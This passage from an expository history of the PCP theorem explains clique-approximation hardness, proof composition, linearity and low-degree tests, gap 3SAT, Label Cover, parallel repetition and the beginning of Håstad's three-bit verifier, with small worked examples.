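| TT | p₄, p₁ | different | 01, 10 |

No proof passes all four checks, because the first three force p₁ and p₄ to be equal. The proof 0000 passes three of them, so the best proof has acceptance probability 3/4.

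The graph has one vertex for each combination of a coin outcome and a pair of answers that the verifier would accept, which makes eight vertices here. An edge joins two vertices unless they assign different values to the same bit. For example, the vertex HH-00 stands for p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 0. It has an edge to HT-00, where p₂ is also 0, but not to HT-11, where p₂ is 1. It has edges to both TH vertices because they involve only p₃ and p₄.

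HH-00, HT-00 and TH-00 form a clique of three vertices, and their values together give the proof 0000. HT-00, TH-00 and TT-01 form another clique, which gives 1000, a proof that fails the HH check and passes the others. The graph contains eight cliques of three, one for each proof that passes three checks. It contains no clique of four. Two vertices with the same coin outcome always contradict each other, so a clique of four would need one vertex from each row of the table. Its values would then form a proof that passes every check, and no such proof exists.

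If the TT check accepts equal bits instead, the four vertices labelled 00 form a clique, and the proof 0000 always passes.

The argument works for any verifier with r coins. Take the best proof and collect the vertices for all the coin outcomes on which the verifier accepts it. They come from a single proof, so they never contradict each other, and they form a clique. Conversely, the vertices of any clique have different coin outcomes and agree on every bit they share. One can copy their values into a proof and fill in the remaining bits at will, and this proof passes at least as many outcomes as the clique has vertices. Hence

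size of the largest clique = 2^r × acceptance probability of the best proof.

### What an approximation would reveal

With completeness 1 and soundness error 1/2, a true claim gives a graph with a clique of 2^r vertices, and a false claim gives one whose largest clique has at most half as many. An algorithm that estimated the size of the largest clique to within any factor smaller than 2 could therefore decide whether the claim is true, even without finding the clique.

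Repeating the check widens the gap. If the toy verifier runs three times and accepts only if every run accepts, the best proof of its false claim passes in 27 of 64 outcomes instead of 3 of 4. Feige and colleagues point out that the gap can also be widened directly in the graph, by taking the graph's product with itself. Each vertex of the product is a pair of old vertices, and two pairs share an edge if their first vertices are the same or adjacent and so are their second vertices. This squares the size of the largest clique. Repeating the product turns a gap of 2 into 4, then 16, so a polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the largest clique's size within any constant factor could decide the claim.

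This helps only if the graph is small enough to write down. If the checker tosses r coins and reads q bits, the graph can have 2^(r+q) vertices, so each extra toss or bit can double its size. Feige and colleagues therefore tried to use fewer coin tosses. Babai and colleagues had less reason to do so because they cared about the checker's running time.

One of the savings Feige and colleagues make is in the step that checks all the clauses of a formula at once. Each clause contributes a quantity that should be 0, but in a finite field F, nonzero quantities can add up to 0. Multiplying each quantity by its own random weight would make this unlikely, but a million clauses would need a million random numbers. Feige and colleagues draw only 20, r₀ to r₁₉, and compute each clause's weight by writing the clause's number in binary and multiplying the r's at the positions where a 1 appears. Clause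 5, which is 101 in binary, gets the weight r₀r₂. The weighted sum is then a polynomial in the 20 random numbers, with the clauses' quantities as its coefficients. If any coefficient is nonzero, the chance that the sum is 0 is at most 20/|F|, by the Schwartz-Zippel lemma.

Sum-check takes about log n rounds, and each round uses one random field element and a few coefficients. The field needs only somewhat more than 100 log n elements, so each element takes about log log n bits to write down. The number of coins and the number of bits read are therefore each O(log n · log log n), which gives a graph with n^(O(log log n)) vertices.

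That is slightly more than polynomial. The exponent log log n (with logarithms to base 2) is 4 when n is 65,536 and reaches 5 only at about 4.3 billion, but it eventually passes any fixed number. Feige and colleagues could conclude that if a polynomial-time algorithm approximates the largest clique within any constant factor, then every problem in NP has an algorithm that runs in time n^(O(log log n)). The title of their 1991 conference paper therefore called the approximation "almost" NP-complete. By repeating the check more often, they also ruled out much weaker approximations, within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) on a graph of n vertices, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm whose running time is n raised to a power of log n.

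Arora and Safra considered this strong evidence, since theorists widely believed that satisfiability had no subexponential algorithm. To reach the same conclusion from P ≠ NP alone, Feige and colleagues needed a verifier that tossed O(log n) coins and read O(log n) bits, because the graph would then have polynomial size. They left this as an open problem, and Arora and Safra solved it in early 1992.

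### Why so few coins keep a problem in NP

Their main theorem is

NP = PCP[O(log n), O(log n)].

One direction is as easy as in the PCP theorem itself, because with O(log n) coins an ordinary checker can read the whole proof and try every coin outcome in polynomial time. PCP[O(log n), q] therefore lies in NP whenever q, the number of bits read in each run, is polynomial.

This argument fails with log n · log log n coins, because there are too many outcomes to try in polynomial time. The class that Feige and colleagues had defined contains NP but might also contain harder problems, so it did not give an exact description of NP.

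Arora and Safra also observe that if the number of coins the verifier tosses and the number of bits it reads both grew more slowly than log n, then P would equal NP. The clique construction would turn an input of size n into a graph with fewer than n^δ vertices, for any δ > 0 once n is large. Finding a clique of a given size is itself a problem in NP, so one could repeat the construction on each new graph until the graph was small enough to search exhaustively. This argument does not rule out a verifier that tosses about log n coins but reads far fewer bits.

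### Proving that the verifier would accept

To prove the other direction, Arora and Safra start from verifiers like those of 1991. With a suitable encoding, such a verifier needs only O(log n) coins, but it reads too many bits. This can be improved because the verifier has little left to do after reading them. Once it has tossed its coins, and before it reads any bits, it can work out a circuit, a network of logic gates that takes the bits as input and outputs "accept" or "reject". This circuit is tiny compared with the original claim.

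In composition, an outer verifier tosses coins and works out which positions in the proof to look at and which circuit to apply to the answers, but does not read the answers. The prover instead supplies a second proof that the circuit would accept them, and an inner verifier checks it by reading only a few bits.

An ordinary probabilistically checkable proof does not work as the inner proof, because it establishes only that some input satisfies the circuit. In the toy example, 00 satisfies the HH check and 01 satisfies the TT check. A dishonest prover could supply valid inner proofs for all four checks, even though no single outer proof passes them all. The inner verifier has to establish that the circuit accepts the answers actually written in the outer proof, without reading them in full.

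If the proof contained those answers as plain text, the inner verifier would almost certainly miss a single changed bit. So the prover encodes each answer with an error-correcting code, as Babai and colleagues had required for the claim itself.

The prover must also encode each answer separately. A position in the outer proof can come up under many coin outcomes, each time alongside different positions. In the toy example, p₁ appears in both the HH check and the TT check. If the prover encoded the answers to each check as one block, it could use p₁ = 0 in one block and p₁ = 1 in the other. With separate encodings, every check that involves p₁ uses the same encoded copy. The inner verifier must therefore handle an input in several encoded pieces, and much of Arora and Safra's technical work goes into building such a verifier.

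The composed proof has two parts. The first contains an encoding of each symbol of the outer proof, where a symbol is a string of bits that the outer verifier would read as one answer. The second contains an inner proof for each outcome of the outer verifier's coin tosses. If the claim is true, the prover can encode a correct outer proof and write a valid inner proof for every outcome, so the new verifier always accepts.

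Suppose instead that the claim is false. Replace each encoded symbol by the symbol whose codeword lies nearest to it, which yields an ordinary proof for the outer verifier. (Where no codeword is close, the inner verifier will probably reject anyway, and any symbol will do.) Since the claim is false, the outer verifier would accept this proof with probability at most e, its soundness error. For all other coin outcomes, the nearest codewords hold answers that the circuit rejects, and the inner verifier accepts with probability at most its own soundness error e₁. The new verifier's error is therefore at most

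e + (1 − e)e₁ = e + e₁ − e·e₁,

the form in which Arora and colleagues give it. Arora and Safra first run each verifier twice to bring its error down from 1/2 to 1/4. Composition then gives at most 7/16, which is still below 1/2.

### How coins and queries combine

The new verifier tosses the coins of both verifiers, so its total is the sum of theirs. But the inner verifier's input is only the small circuit, so the number of coins it needs depends on the circuit's size, not the size of the original claim. If the circuit has size (log n)³, an inner verifier that needs a logarithmic number of coins adds only O(log log n) to the total. The outer verifier still tosses O(log n) coins, so there are polynomially many inner proofs and the composed proof has polynomial length.

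The number of bits read also depends on the circuit's size, and composition reduces this number most. If the outer and inner verifiers each read the cube of the logarithm of their input's size, then composition replaces (log n)³ with roughly the cube of log((log n)³). For n = 2^1000, that reduces a billion bits to about 27,000. The reduction is less dramatic for smaller inputs. For n equal to a million, it is from about 8,000 bits to 2,200. These estimates ignore constant factors.

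Arora and Safra instead start with a verifier that reads only about √(log n) symbols, but each symbol has about 2^(√(log n)) bits. They then compose this verifier with itself several times. The following figures take log₂ n = 256, so that the roots are whole numbers, and leave out constant factors.

| | Symbols read | Bits per symbol | Total bits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before composition | 16 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
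| After one composition | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| After two compositions | 16 | 4 | 64 |

Each composition halves the power of log n in the exponent, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. Arora and Safra stop after a fixed number of rounds because the neglected constants multiply and could grow very fast. The symbols then still have 2^((log n)^c) bits for some small c, which for large n is more than any power of log n. A final composition, with a different inner verifier that decides much faster, shrinks the symbols to a small power of log n.

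The number of symbols stays at about √(log n) throughout. The inner verifier has to look at each encoded answer at least once, or a wrong one could go undetected, but it does not have to look at each many times. If the outer verifier asks for Q answers and the inner one would need q queries for a single encoded answer, the total is about Q + q instead of Q times q, which Arora and Safra say should be surprising. Composition makes the answers shorter but cannot reduce Q, so getting the total down to a constant would require an outer verifier that asks for a constant number of answers.

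*Composition of low-error 2-query PCPs using decodable PCPs* also describes composition as a way to shrink the alphabet of a proof, and calls it essential to every construction known when the paper appeared.

With O(log n) coins and fewer than log n bits read, the clique graph has polynomial size, so Arora and Safra could drop the "almost". If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the largest clique within any constant factor, or even within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1/2−ε)) on a graph of n vertices. Bellare, Goldreich and Sudan later showed in *Free Bits and Non-Approximability* that, conversely, a strong enough NP-hardness result for approximating cliques would yield efficient verifiers for NP. Anyone who proves such a result therefore builds probabilistically checkable proofs, at least implicitly.

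Arora and Safra were less enthusiastic about checking mathematics. Their theorem implies that a verifier can check a suitably rewritten formal proof in arithmetic by reading fewer than log n bits, but they suspected that this was mostly of theoretical interest.

### Which version proved what

Later accounts give different figures for the number of bits read. Arora and colleagues put it at √(log n), as do Harsha and Sridharan (2007) in *Lecture 2*, while others give a power of log log n. The journal version of Arora and Safra's paper proves that (log n)^(1/2+ε) bits are enough for every fixed ε > 0, and the √(log n) figure drops the ε. The abstract of the 1992 conference version, *Probabilistic checking of proofs; A new characterization of NP*, gives only a "sub-logarithmic number of queries", which is consistent with the journal result.

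A little later, after the first draft had circulated, Arora and Safra, together with Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, noticed that a more careful analysis of the same techniques gives a bound of (log log n)². O'Donnell describes their manuscript as unpublished and possibly unwritten. Arora and Safra state the bound in the journal paper but omit the proof as very complicated. The bound is much better than √(log n) for large enough n, although, ignoring constants, it becomes smaller only when n exceeds 2^65,536. By the time the paper appeared in 1998, there was little reason to write the proof out, because Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy had already reduced the number of bits to a constant.

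## A constant number of bits, 1992 to 1998

Arora and colleagues reduced the number of bits read from Arora and Safra's slowly growing number to a constant by composing two verifiers, neither of which is good enough alone. The first reads only a few places in a proof of polynomial length, but each place holds a long string of bits. The second reads only a few bits, but needs an exponentially long proof. The exponentially long proof is easier to follow, and a small example has only 520 bits.

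### Two tables for three unknowns

Take three equations in the unknown bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, with arithmetic modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

x₁x₂ + x₃ = 1

x₁x₃ + x₂ = 1

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1

The first two equations have three solutions: 011, 101 and 110, in the order x₁x₂x₃. None of these satisfies the third equation, which holds only when the number of 1s is odd, so the full system has no solution. Deciding whether a system of such quadratic equations has a solution is NP-complete. An "and" gate in a circuit, with inputs a and b and output c, becomes the equation ab + c = 0, and other gates translate similarly. A method for checking these systems therefore works for every problem in NP.

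Suppose a prover claims only that the first two equations have a solution, and has 110 in mind. The ordinary witness would be those three bits, but here the prover writes out two tables instead. Table A lists the value at 110 of every linear function, meaning every sum of some of the unknowns.

| Function | 0 | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁+x₂ | x₁+x₃ | x₂+x₃ | x₁+x₂+x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
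| Value at 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Table B does the same for quadratic functions. There are nine products of two unknowns, counting x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ separately, and 2^9 = 512 possible sums of these products, so B has 512 bits. Linear terms don't need extra bits, because each unknown is a bit and equals its own square (x₃ = x₃x₃). The left side of each equation, or of any sum of equations, is therefore one of the 512 functions.

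For n unknowns, the two tables together have 2^n + 2^(n²) bits. With 100 unknowns, that number has 3,011 digits. Nobody could write such a proof down, but the verifier needs only about n² coin tosses to pick a random place in it.

If the tables come from an actual assignment, the verifier can check an equation by looking up one bit. The rest of its work guards against tables that no assignment would produce.

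### The linearity test

In an honest table A, the entry for f + g is the sum of the entries for f and g. Conversely, any table with this property for all pairs of functions comes from an assignment, whose values are the entries for x₁, x₂ and x₃. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, who were studying programs that test and correct themselves, had proposed a random check for this property. The verifier picks f and g at random, reads the entries for f, g and f + g, and rejects if the third is not the sum of the first two.

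If the prover changes the entry for x₁ in the table above from 1 to 0, the verifier has a 28 percent chance of catching the change. It rejects when the pair (f, g) uses the altered entry exactly once, which 18 of the 64 possible pairs do.

In general, if one would have to change a fraction d of the entries to make a table linear, the test rejects it with probability at least d. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, presents a short proof of this, which Bellare and four co-authors published in 1996:

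1. Write +1 for each 0 in the table and −1 for each 1, and call the result T. Addition turns into multiplication, so the test accepts when T(f)·T(g)·T(f+g) is 1 and rejects when it is −1. If R is the probability of rejection, the average of this product over all pairs is 1 − 2R.
2. For each linear table L, let c(L) be the fraction of entries on which T agrees with L, minus the fraction on which it disagrees. The linear tables behave like perpendicular axes in space. T is the sum of all the c(L)·L, and the squares of the numbers c(L) add up to 1.
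3. Substitute this sum for T in the product. The terms that mix different linear tables average out to 0, which leaves the sum of the cubes of the c(L). So 1 − 2R equals the sum of the cubes.
4. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(L) times the sum of the squares, which is just the largest c(L). For the nearest linear table this is 1 − 2d. Hence 1 − 2R ≤ 1 − 2d, and R ≥ d.

The same test works for table B, whose entries also have to add up in this way.

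### Self-correction

A table with a tiny fraction of false entries will usually pass the linearity test, and a dishonest prover can place those entries exactly where the verifier will look. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also solved this problem. To learn the value of a function f, the verifier picks a random function g, reads the entries for f + g and g, and adds them. In a linear table, the sum is the entry for f.

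Each of the two places, taken alone, is uniformly random, so if a fraction ε of the table's entries is false, the result is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε for any f the verifier asks about. In the table with the altered entry, reading x₁ directly always gives the wrong value, but reading it indirectly does so only if g is 0 or x₁, two of the eight possible choices.

### Do the two tables match?

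Both tables can be linear even when the prover is cheating. Suppose the three equations have no common solution, but a prover wants to show that they do. It writes table A for the assignment 100, then fills table B as if x₁x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ were all 1 and the other six products were 0. Every equation holds according to table B. The first comes to x₁x₂ + x₃x₃ = 1 + 0. But table A gives x₂ as 0, so x₁x₂ cannot be 1.

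The verifier looks for such contradictions by picking two random linear functions f and g and multiplying them out. If f = x₁ + x₃ and g = x₂ + x₃, the product is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₃x₂ + x₃x₃. B's entry for this product should equal A's entry for f times A's entry for g. Against the prover just described, the verifier finds a contradiction whenever f includes x₁ and g includes exactly one of x₂ and x₃. Each condition holds with probability 1/2, so the verifier rejects with probability 1/4.

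No mismatched pair of linear tables passes with probability greater than 3/4. If the tables don't match, the 3 × 3 grid of products according to B differs somewhere from the grid of true products for the assignment in A, so the grid of differences has a nonzero entry. A random f adds up a random selection of rows from the grid of differences, and the sum is a nonzero row with probability at least 1/2. When it is, a random g adds up a random selection of that row's entries and gets 1 with probability 1/2. The test therefore detects the mismatch with probability at least 1/4. The argument is the same for n unknowns. A blueprint for a computer-checked version of this proof, *the PCP Theorem in Lean*, also covers larger fields F, where mismatched tables pass with probability at most 1 − (1 − 1/|F|)², which is 3/4 when F has two elements.

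The verifier must read B indirectly here, by self-correction, because only 50 of the 512 quadratic functions are products of two linear ones. A prover could falsify B's values on all 50, and B would still agree with a linear function on more than 90 percent of its entries. With more unknowns, the prover would need to change a far smaller fraction of B.

### Checking all the equations at once

The verifier now has good evidence that the tables come from some assignment, but it must still check that this assignment solves the equations. It tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the ones that come up heads. Checking a single random equation would be no better than checking a random line of an ordinary proof, since the assignment may violate only one equation in a million.

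If the assignment violates at least one equation, it violates this sum with probability exactly 1/2. The sum fails when the verifier has picked an odd number of violated equations, and the coin for any one of them decides whether the number is odd or even. Suppose a dishonest prover supplies correct tables for the assignment 110, which violates only the third equation. If the verifier adds the first and third equations, it gets x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ = 0. The left side at 110 is 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the verifier rejects.

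The following table lists the tests. ε bounds the fraction of entries in each proof table that differ from the nearest linear table.

| Test | Bits read | What is wrong | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity of A and of B | 6 | a fraction d of either table must change | at least d |
| Match between A and B | 4 | B has the wrong products | at least 1/4 − 4ε |
| Random sum of equations | 2 | the assignment violates an equation | at least 1/2 − 2ε |

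Setting ε to 1/20 gives the best result. If either table is further than 1/20 from linear, the linearity test rejects with probability at least 1/20. Otherwise, one of the other tests rejects with at least that probability. A run therefore reads 12 bits and rejects a false claim with probability at least 1/20. Repeating it 14 times, which takes 168 bits, brings the soundness error below 1/2. Arora and colleagues used an older, weaker analysis of the linearity test and put the error of a single run at 35/36.

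Reading 168 bits is inefficient for a system with three unknowns, but the same number is enough for a system with a million.

### Collecting many answers in one symbol

The other verifier's proof must have polynomial length. Arora and colleagues start from a verifier that tosses O(log n) coins and reads (log n)^c bits scattered over the proof, for some constant c. Composition can shorten the answers but cannot reduce their number, so the researchers first need to gather the scattered bits into a constant number of long symbols.

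The prover encodes the old N-bit proof as a polynomial p in about log N / log log N variables. The field's size is a power of log N, and the degree of p is less than (log N)². The table of all values of p then has length polynomial in N.

The verifier must again test whether the table is close to such a polynomial. It cannot do this by reading a constant number of values, because a polynomial of degree d can take any values at d + 1 points of a line. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, point out that the prover has to supply a second table for this reason. For every line through the space, it lists the d + 1 coefficients of the one-variable polynomial that p becomes on that line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, reads one symbol from each table, and checks that they agree.

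Suppose the field has more than about d³ elements and δ is small enough. If this low-degree test rejects with probability at most δ, then the table of values differs from some polynomial of degree d on at most a fraction 2δ of its points. Rubinfeld and Sudan had earlier analysed a test whose number of queries grew with the degree but not with the number of variables. Arora and Safra's test used a number of queries that grew with the number of variables but not with the degree. Arora and colleagues combined the two analyses to obtain a test that makes two queries, whatever the degree and the number of variables.

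The proof constructs the polynomial by a vote. For each line, it takes the polynomial of degree d that agrees with the table at the most points on that line. The polynomials for the lines through a point x each give a value at x, and the most common one becomes the corrected value. If this differs from the value in the table, at least half of the lines through x have polynomials that disagree with the table at x. The test rarely finds such disagreements, so the corrected values differ from the table at few points. The harder step is to show that the corrected values form a polynomial of low degree. Two random lines that cross at a point lie in a common plane, and a theorem of Arora and Safra about polynomials in two variables shows that the polynomials for the two lines almost always give the same value at that point.

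The table of lines also allows self-correction. To find p(x), the verifier picks a random line through x, checks that line's polynomial against the table of values at another random point on the line, and evaluates the polynomial at x.

The verifier still needs many values of p, and a curve lets it obtain them all at once. For an example small enough to check by hand, let p(x, y) = xy, with arithmetic modulo 101, and suppose the verifier wants the values at (1, 2), (2, 5) and (5, 6). The curve (1 + t², 2 + 4t − t²) passes through these points at t = 0, 1 and 2. Along the curve, p becomes a polynomial in t alone:

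(1 + t²)(2 + 4t − t²) = −t⁴ + 4t³ + t² + 4t + 2.

The prover supplies this polynomial as a single symbol, and its values at 0, 1 and 2 are the three answers, 2, 10 and 30. To check the symbol, the verifier picks a random t, say 5. At t = 5 the curve is at (26, 98), where p should be 23, and the prover's polynomial also gives 23. A different polynomial of degree at most 4 could agree with the right one at no more than 4 of the 101 values of t.

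With l questions, the polynomial along the curve has degree at most (l − 1)d, which is still a power of log n. The table needs only polynomially many entries, because the verifier uses just one curve for each outcome of the coins that choose its questions. A table with an entry for every possible curve would be too long. When the input comes in one piece, the verifier reads eight symbols in each run, and the length of each symbol in bits is a power of log n.

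### Two compositions

Arora and colleagues first repeat the verifier's checks to reduce its error to 1/16, then compose it with a second verifier of the same kind. The second verifier works on a circuit whose size is a power of log n, so its symbols are a power of log log n bits long. They use the exponentially long proof only in the second composition.

| | Symbols read | Bits per symbol | Coins | Soundness error |
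|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer verifier | constant | a power of log n | O(log n) | 1/16 |
| After one composition | constant | a power of log log n | O(log n) | at most 2/16 |
| After two compositions | constant | 1 | O(log n) | at most 3/16 |

Using the exponentially long proof before any composition would make the whole proof too long. Checking it for a circuit of size s takes about s² coins. If s is log n or more, that is at least about (log n)² coins, and the proof has about n^(log n) places. After one composition, s is only a fixed power of log log n, so s² is eventually smaller than log n and the exponentially long proof is short enough to use.

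This establishes that NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]. The paper does not give a value for the constant. Other researchers soon showed that 29 bits are enough for an error of 1/2, and by the time the journal version appeared in 1998 they had reduced this to 22, then 16, then 9. Amireddy and his co-authors think algebraic proofs of the theorem are difficult mainly because of composition and the work of preparing verifiers for it. Irit Dinur later found a very different proof.

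### A formula with a gap

The PCP theorem can be stated equivalently as the NP-hardness of a gap problem, with no mention of proofs or coin tosses. A gap problem asks an algorithm to distinguish between two kinds of instance that are far from each other. In the gap version of 3SAT, the algorithm must decide whether a formula is satisfiable or every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of its clauses, given that one of the two holds. The PCP theorem is equivalent to this problem being NP-hard for some fixed ε > 0. This means that a polynomial-time procedure can turn any claim in NP into a 3SAT formula that is satisfiable if the claim is true, and in which every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the clauses if the claim is false.

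The derivation from the PCP theorem starts with a verifier that tosses r coins and reads q bits. Each position in the proof becomes a variable. For each of the 2^r coin outcomes, at most 2^q combinations of answers make the verifier reject, and each needs one clause with q entries to rule it out. Clauses with more than three entries can be split using extra variables. For example, (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ c ∨ d), and some value of y satisfies both new clauses exactly when the original clause holds. This gives at most q·2^q clauses for each coin outcome.

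If the claim is true, the bits of a correct proof satisfy all of these clauses, once the extra variables have suitable values. If the claim is false, any assignment to the variables still spells out a proof, and the verifier rejects it on at least half of the coin outcomes. Each of those outcomes contributes at least one violated clause. The violated fraction is therefore at least

(2^r / 2) / (q·2^q·2^r) = 1 / (q·2^(q+1)).

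This number is small, but it does not depend on n. In the four-bit verifier from the clique example, the check that p₁ and p₂ are equal becomes two clauses, (p₁ ∨ ¬p₂) and (¬p₁ ∨ p₂), and the four checks give eight clauses in total. Since no proof passes more than three checks, no assignment satisfies more than seven of the eight clauses.

For the other direction, suppose that the gap problem is NP-hard. The prover supplies an assignment to the gap formula as its proof. The verifier computes the formula from the claim, picks one clause at random using O(log n) coins, and reads the values of its three variables. It always accepts a satisfying assignment. If the claim is false, it rejects with probability at least ε, and about 0.7/ε repetitions bring its error below 1/2. Checking random clauses fails on ordinary formulas, but it works here because the gap guarantees many violated clauses when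 the claim is false.

The usual proof that 3SAT is NP-complete does not produce a gap. It encodes a computation as a formula with a few clauses for each step. A false computation needs only one wrong step, so even when the claim is false, some assignment satisfies nearly all the clauses. In 1988 Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, as quoted by Arora and Barak, doubted that such a construction could ever create a gap, because they thought of computation as an "inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object".

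### What became hard to approximate

The gap immediately limits how well algorithms can approximate MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. For some fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor 1 + ε of the maximum unless P = NP. Crude approximation is easy. For example, if every clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8.

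In 1991, many other problems also had algorithms that came within some constant factor of the optimum, but nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm could get within 1 percent, or within any other margin one might choose. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had grouped many of these problems into a class called MAX SNP, and had shown that if one of the hardest problems in the class can be approximated within every margin, then so can all the others. MAX-3SAT is one of these hardest problems, so the theorem settled the question for all of them. For each problem the theorem covers, approximation within some factor above 1 is NP-hard. These problems include dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, finding the shortest string that contains a given list of strings, and planning the shortest round trip when the distances obey the triangle inequality.

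Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. It shows how a gap passes from one problem to another. A simple algorithm finds a set at most twice the minimum size by repeatedly picking an edge that the set does not yet touch and adding both of its endpoints. Any solution must include at least one of those two endpoints.

A gap formula with m clauses, each with three different variables, can be converted into a graph with seven vertices per clause, one for each way of satisfying the clause. An edge joins two vertices if they belong to the same clause or give some variable different values. The largest set of vertices with no edges between them contains one vertex for each clause that the best assignment satisfies, and the remaining vertices form the smallest vertex cover. If the formula is satisfiable, this cover has 7m − m = 6m vertices.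 If every assignment violates at least 1 percent of the clauses, it has at least 6.01m. A polynomial-time algorithm that always found a cover within a factor of 1.001 of the smallest could tell these cases apart, and so could decide every problem in NP. The 1 percent is only illustrative, since the paper shows that some gap exists without calculating it.

The theorem still allows good approximation for some similar problems. In 1996 Arora found a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any chosen margin of the shortest round trip between points in the plane, measured by straight-line distance.

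The result for cliques is much stronger. Approximating the largest clique in a graph with N vertices is NP-hard even within a factor of N^ε, for some fixed ε > 0, whereas Arora and Safra's factor grew more slowly than any power of N. Repeating the verifier's check about log n times reduces its error to a power of 1/n, but using fresh coins each time takes about (log n)² coins and makes the clique graph too large. A known technique recycles the coins by taking a random step from one run's coins to the next in a fixed, well-connected graph where each vertex has a constant number of neighbours. Each extra run then needs only a constant number of new coins, and the error still falls exponentially. The total number of coins stays at O(log n), and so does the number of bits read, because each run reads a constant number. The clique graph therefore has polynomial size, and its largest clique is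 smaller by a factor of N^ε when the claim is false.

### What a weak judge gains

Arora and Barak recall a newspaper article about the theorem with the headline "New shortcut found for long math proofs!" The shortcut only reduces how much of a proof must be read, because every claim in NP already had a witness that could be checked in full. The theorem offers no new way to check that a formula has no satisfying assignment. With proofs of exponential length, a verifier that uses polynomially many coin flips and reads a constant number of bits can check all of NEXP, but those proofs are too long to write out.

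The judge must still read the whole statement, which can be long. For example, if the claim is that a million-line program meets its specification, the statement includes both the program and the specification.

To write a checkable proof, a prover must already have a witness. Arora and colleagues note that one can turn a satisfying assignment into a checkable proof in polynomial time, and can also recover a satisfying assignment in polynomial time from any text that the verifier accepts with probability at least 1/2. A prover whose text passes reliably has therefore in effect written down a witness. But the theorem doesn't help anyone find a witness, and a prover who has only strong informal reasons to believe a claim has nothing to encode. Bernard Chazelle (2001) makes this point in *The PCP Theorem*, a lecture for the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, and adds that the theorem models readers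 of proofs as fact-checkers. Mathematicians mostly read proofs to understand the ideas in them, which a few random bits of an encoded proof don't convey.

The judge's confidence in an accepted claim should depend partly on how many of the claims it receives are true. Suppose the judge makes enough runs that a false claim passes with probability at most one in a million. If only one in a thousand claims is true, then at most about one in a thousand accepted claims will be false. A few more runs would reduce this fraction as far as the judge likes.

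Acceptance is evidence that the statement is true, but little evidence that the original argument for it was correct. Suppose a mathematician writes a formal proof of a true theorem and gets one step wrong. An encoding of that text will probably fail the check. But if the mathematician, or the program that does the encoding, repairs the step or uses a different proof, the judge will accept without detecting the original error. To find out which proof the accepted text contains, a reader has to decode it, which means reading far more than a constant number of bits.

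## The limits of approximation, 1995 to 2026

Arora and colleagues proved in 1992 that the gap was positive but did not specify its size, which left open whether an algorithm could always come within a tenth of a percent of the best assignment for MAX-3SAT. To find the exact limits, theorists had to learn how few bits a verifier needs and how small its error can be.

### Label Cover and parallel repetition

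Most of this work starts from a game with two provers, Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate. The game uses a 3SAT formula that is either satisfiable or has at least 1 percent of its clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. The verifier picks a random clause and sends it to Alice, who replies with values for its three variables that satisfy the clause. The verifier also picks one of the three variables at random and asks Bob for its value. It accepts if the two answers agree on that variable.

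If the formula is satisfiable, Alice and Bob can always win by answering from one satisfying assignment. Otherwise, Bob's answers form an assignment that violates at least 1 percent of the clauses. To satisfy such a clause, Alice has to contradict Bob about at least one of its variables, and the verifier has at least a 1 in 3 chance of asking Bob about that variable. So they win with probability at most 299/300.

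Label Cover is the same game written as a constraint problem. Each question becomes a vertex, each pair of questions that the verifier may ask together becomes an edge, and a label on a vertex is the answer to that question. A labelling satisfies an edge if the verifier would accept the labels on its two vertices. The value of an instance is the largest fraction of edges that a labelling can satisfy, which equals the provers' best chance of winning.

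A test with an error of 299/300 is nearly useless. Playing 1,400 rounds one after another would reduce the error to below 1 percent, but the verifier would then read 2,800 labels. To read only two, it has to send Alice 1,400 clauses at once and Bob 1,400 variables at once. Each prover can then let every answer depend on the whole list of questions, so the errors no longer simply multiply.

Uriel Feige found a game in which playing two copies at once doesn't help the verifier at all. Two provers, Alice and Bob, each receive a random bit and have to name a prover and a bit. They win if their answers match and the named prover received the named bit. One of them always has to guess the other's bit, so they win with probability at most 1/2. If they played two copies independently, they would win both with probability at most 1/4. They do better if both name Alice in the first copy and Bob in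 the second, and both assume that Alice's first bit equals Bob's second. They then win both copies if the two bits are equal and lose both otherwise, so their chance of winning both is still 1/2.

Ran Raz proved in 1995 that in any two-prover game with value below 1, the chance of winning k copies at once falls exponentially in k, though possibly more slowly than the value raised to the power k. (The OpenAI results of 2026 include a version for entangled provers, a problem on which Yuen recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*.) Together, Raz's theorem and the PCP theorem imply that for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell Label Cover instances of value 1 from those of value at most ε, with a number of possible labels that depends only on ε (Fei, Minzer and Wang, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, 2026).

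Two queries are therefore enough for any error, if each answer can be long. With k copies, Alice has 7^k possible answers, and a formula with m clauses gives m^k lists of questions, which is polynomial in m for any fixed k. With k = 1,400, however, the instance would be too large to write down.

### Håstad's three bits

In 1997 Johan Håstad found a verifier that reads three bits and checks one equation. For any ε > 0, it can have completeness 1 − ε and soundness error 1/2 + ε.

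The proof begins as a labelling of a Label Cover instance with a tiny soundness error. The prover replaces each label with its long code, a table that gives the value, at that label, of every function from labels to bits. In the single-clause game Alice has seven possible answers, so there are 2^7 = 128 functions and her table has 128 bits. With ten clauses at once, the number of bits in her table would have about 85 million digits, but the table's size does not grow with the formula.

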